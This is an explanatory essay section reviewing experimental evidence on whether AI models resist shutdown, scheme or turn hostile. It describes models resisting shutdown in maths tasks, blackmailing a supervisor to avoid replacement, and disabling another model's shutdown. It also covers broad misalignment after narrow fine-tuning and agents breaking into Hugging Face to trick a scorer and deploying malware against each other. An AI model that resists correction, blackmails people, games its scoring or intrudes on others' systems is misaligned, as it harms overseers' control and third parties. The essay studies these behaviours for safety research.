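People also deceive others to get ahead. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* observes that candidates in tests, job interviews and elections often misrepresent themselves. The commenter thinks this makes scheming worth considering, but is not enough to make it likely. A model trained on text describing such behaviour would have many examples to learn from.

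How much the human starting point matters depends on how later training changes it. One participant in that discussion thinks deceptive goals are unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text, and worries more about what happens afterwards. If developers later reward the model for completing long tasks, motives that were rare at first can become common, as in the table. Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train for long-term goals on purpose. The human-like motives are more likely to survive if the later training is brief or mainly rewards what people intended.

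We can't yet infer which goals training gave a model from its good behaviour. *From personas to intentions* argues that most existing methods describe how a model behaves in familiar situations, but don't distinguish between motives that would explain the same behaviour. Training could therefore improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its goals. GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours doesn't settle the question either, because a schemer that understood what people wanted to hear would also have refused.

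## What do existing AI systems show?

Researchers can test whether an AI system accepts being stopped, or whether it puts its task ahead of someone else's interests. Few of these tests cover every step from survival to harm. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, has tested whether models comply with a shutdown. Nobody gets hurt either way, so its results are evidence only about self-preservation. Anthropic's blackmail experiments concern the link between self-preservation and harm, since the model can avoid replacement by harming someone. Estimates of models' preferences provide some evidence about each separately. Work on emergent misalignment, in which a little bad training makes a model broadly hostile, is evidence about harm, as is a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in which survival seems to have mattered little.

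### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

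Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

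Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports almost the opposite for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The position of the instruction may explain part of the difference. Palisade found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

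Palisade's researchers thought that neither a survival motive nor ambiguous instructions could fully explain why models resisted shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, argues for a simpler explanation. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's test and found that the model was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main goal. When the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

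Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained how to comply, and when it told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted more after learning that the shutdown was permanent. This is good evidence that any such wish in these models was too weak to outweigh a clear instruction.

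Explaining the resistance by task completion is compatible with instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown only for the sake of its task. In Palisade's basic test, the models had problems to solve and no instruction to put shutdown first, so continuing was the better way to do what they had been asked. A clear instruction to put shutdown first changed what they were trying to do and removed the reason to resist. The tests therefore support a narrow form of convergence, in which a model working on a task sometimes resists interruption. They don't show a general preference for staying in operation, which should also appear when a model has nothing left to finish.

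Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. None of the models would have done significant harm by carrying on, and this was one study of one task. Once the request was clear, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks that is very different from resisting when their actions would cause a catastrophe.

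Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of a goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz instead tested whether models would protect other models. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of any task. That makes task completion a less convincing explanation, and the model wasn't protecting itself. It may have acted for a reason we would usually admire in a person, either because it treated shutting down the other model as a harm or because it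 imitated the loyalty that people show one another in its training text.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

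Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. In the main version of the test, the model faced replacement by a system with a conflicting goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. They then removed the threat of replacement, the goal conflict or both.

| | Model faces replacement | No threat to the model |
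|---|---|---|
| Its goal conflicts with the company's plans | Blackmail in up to 96% of trials | Some models leaked confidential documents |
| No conflict | Some models still chose blackmail | No blackmail or leaks |

The leaks come from a separate scenario, so we can't compare their rates directly with the blackmail rates. But the table shows that an agent can do harm to achieve its goal even when nobody threatens it, and that a threat can lead it to do harm even without a conflict over goals.

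The result with the threat alone is harder to explain. In that version, the emails said the new model would be equally capable and have the same goal, so the model's goal gave it little reason to object, as with the chess program whose developers replace it with an equally good player. The model might have doubted the emails, or cared about survival for its own sake. Or it might have followed the pattern of stories in its training text, since an AI that learns both of its coming replacement and of an affair is a familiar set-up for a thriller.

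Lynch and colleagues also designed the emails to leave few promising alternatives to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where its output described the situation as real, and in less than 7 per cent of those where its output described it as a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger, though a model's remarks about being in a test may not reliably show whether it has detected one. Explicit instructions not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it, whereas a sufficiently clear instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour that Palisade tested for.

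None of these percentages estimates the share of self-preserving goals that are harmful, because the experimenters determined how survival was connected to harm when they designed each test. In Anthropic's scenario, blackmail was the most obvious way to avoid replacement, so nearly any model that tried to preserve itself would harm the supervisor. In Palisade's test, a model could keep running without harming anyone, so the harmful share was zero however often models resisted. Anthropic's results do show that current models will sometimes take a harmful route when one is available, which was far from certain for systems trained to be helpful and harmless.

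### Estimating preferences directly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models value without putting them in a dramatic situation. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because order can affect the answer.

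They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

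Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. So utility functions describe large models reasonably well, but many of the models' choices don't follow the fitted utilities.

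Some of the preferences bear on self-preservation. The researchers took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred the first, described a future in which it would prefer the second, and asked the model to compare that future with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to such reversals, especially when the two outcomes differed greatly in utility. They seem to prefer keeping their current values, as Bostrom predicted, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

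The same study also measured models' preferences about power. Larger models strongly disfavoured having coercive power, meaning power that requires physical force, with some exceptions. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them other kinds of power, and this didn't change with scale. So in these models, attachment to existing values grew with scale while the appeal of coercion generally declined. If wanting to preserve a goal normally came with wanting to dominate people, we would expect both to increase with scale.

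Other results are less reassuring. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of having N units of each good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a is 1 for two goods and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of one are worth one unit of the other. If they differ by 1.6, the rate is about five to one. Moderate changes in a model's answers can therefore change the exchange rate a lot, so the direction of a preference is more informative than its exact size.

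The main alternative explanation for all these results is that forced choices create preferences the model wouldn't otherwise act on. A model has to answer "A" or "B" even if it is indifferent, and its answer has no real consequences. GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country more than another if asked directly. Its forced choices might reveal what it really values, or they might only reflect patterns in its training data. Large models choose consistently enough that their answers are unlikely to be pure noise, but even consistent choices could have little effect on what a model does as an agent.

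### Narrow training, broad hostility

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The new model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the examples as well as from the code.

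The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts.

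Other experiments had negative results. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and didn't find the difference that Betley had found in the answers. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and educational code 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The model's internal probabilities did differ in the expected direction, but only slightly.

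### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice while staying helpful about everything else, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misalignment. They found that general misalignment fitted the training examples better than the narrow behaviour did when both changed the model by the same amount, and that small disturbances undermined it less.

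In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule instead. They found no strong examples of a model that learned the bad lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They could have missed some, but the result suggests that ordinary changes to training aren't enough to keep the lesson narrow.

The leading explanation is that a pretrained model already represents many kinds of character. If the simplest way to predict thousands of harmful answers is to assume that a malicious character wrote them, training on those answers can strengthen that character and so change how the model answers everything. Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret, to compare the activity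 before and after training on harmful answers. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a version of o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than written examples about how a malicious character talks. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

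Nadaf tested this idea by identifying a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any bad training. He calculated them by comparing the model's activity on the same response text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while blocking a random set had no effect. Adding them to the original model, which had not been trained on harmful behaviour, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. But blocking the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment didn't isolate a part of the model responsible only for spreading it. Nadaf also started from a model that already had assistant training, so he couldn't tell where the directions originated.

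*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to text. In four models, increasing a single feature led to misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Among a million web documents, those most associated with the features included many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests that models could form such features from ordinary human writing, though the association doesn't prove that the stories created them.

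### How near hostile goals lie to helpful ones

It takes little training to move a model between helpful and hostile behaviour. A few thousand bad examples can produce a hostile model, and Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

This affects the earlier simplicity argument, in which hostile goals were very rare because they needed 30 extra bits. If a pretrained model already represents a malicious character, selecting that character might take only 3 bits, which would reduce the penalty from a factor of about a billion to a factor of eight. The same applies to kind characters. Training on human text could therefore make both kind and hostile goals much more likely than they would be among short programs, and complete indifference less typical.

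Hostile goals can be close without being common, because training also has to move a model towards them. Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour. When they used natural human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

It is also unclear whether these models have hostile goals. In the studies that measured how often they answered badly, they usually gave acceptable answers to most questions, and a model with a settled plan to harm people would have good reason not to praise dictators in front of its developers. The evidence better fits a model that sometimes adopts a hostile role. But a model can still do damage in that role if it has access to money, weapons or other people's computers, so the distinction is less reassuring for agents than for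 chatbots.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of attackers at about 700. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they broke in to look for information about the automated scorer that would help them trick it into passing them.

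METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used other AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR identified neither survival nor hostility to Hugging Face as a motive. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to get information for the others, which a strong survival motive would have discouraged. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them.

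METR warns that it had no time to inspect the classifications closely, and that the AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. The attacking agents had also been trained to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of their willingness to join in. Still, they seem to have acted mainly to get a better score. They treated another company's computers as a place to get something useful, much as the agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model treat a region they don't care about. The harm fell far short of injury or lost livelihoods, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances.

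Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that classic arguments about catastrophe focus on agents that pursue the same misaligned goal in every context. The agents at OpenAI, however, were dangerous because of a goal that depended on their situation. He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked on the same code with instructions to convert it into different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some used increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. The agents attacked each other rather than people, but they became destructive when other agents' work interfered with a task that would be harmless for an agent working alone.
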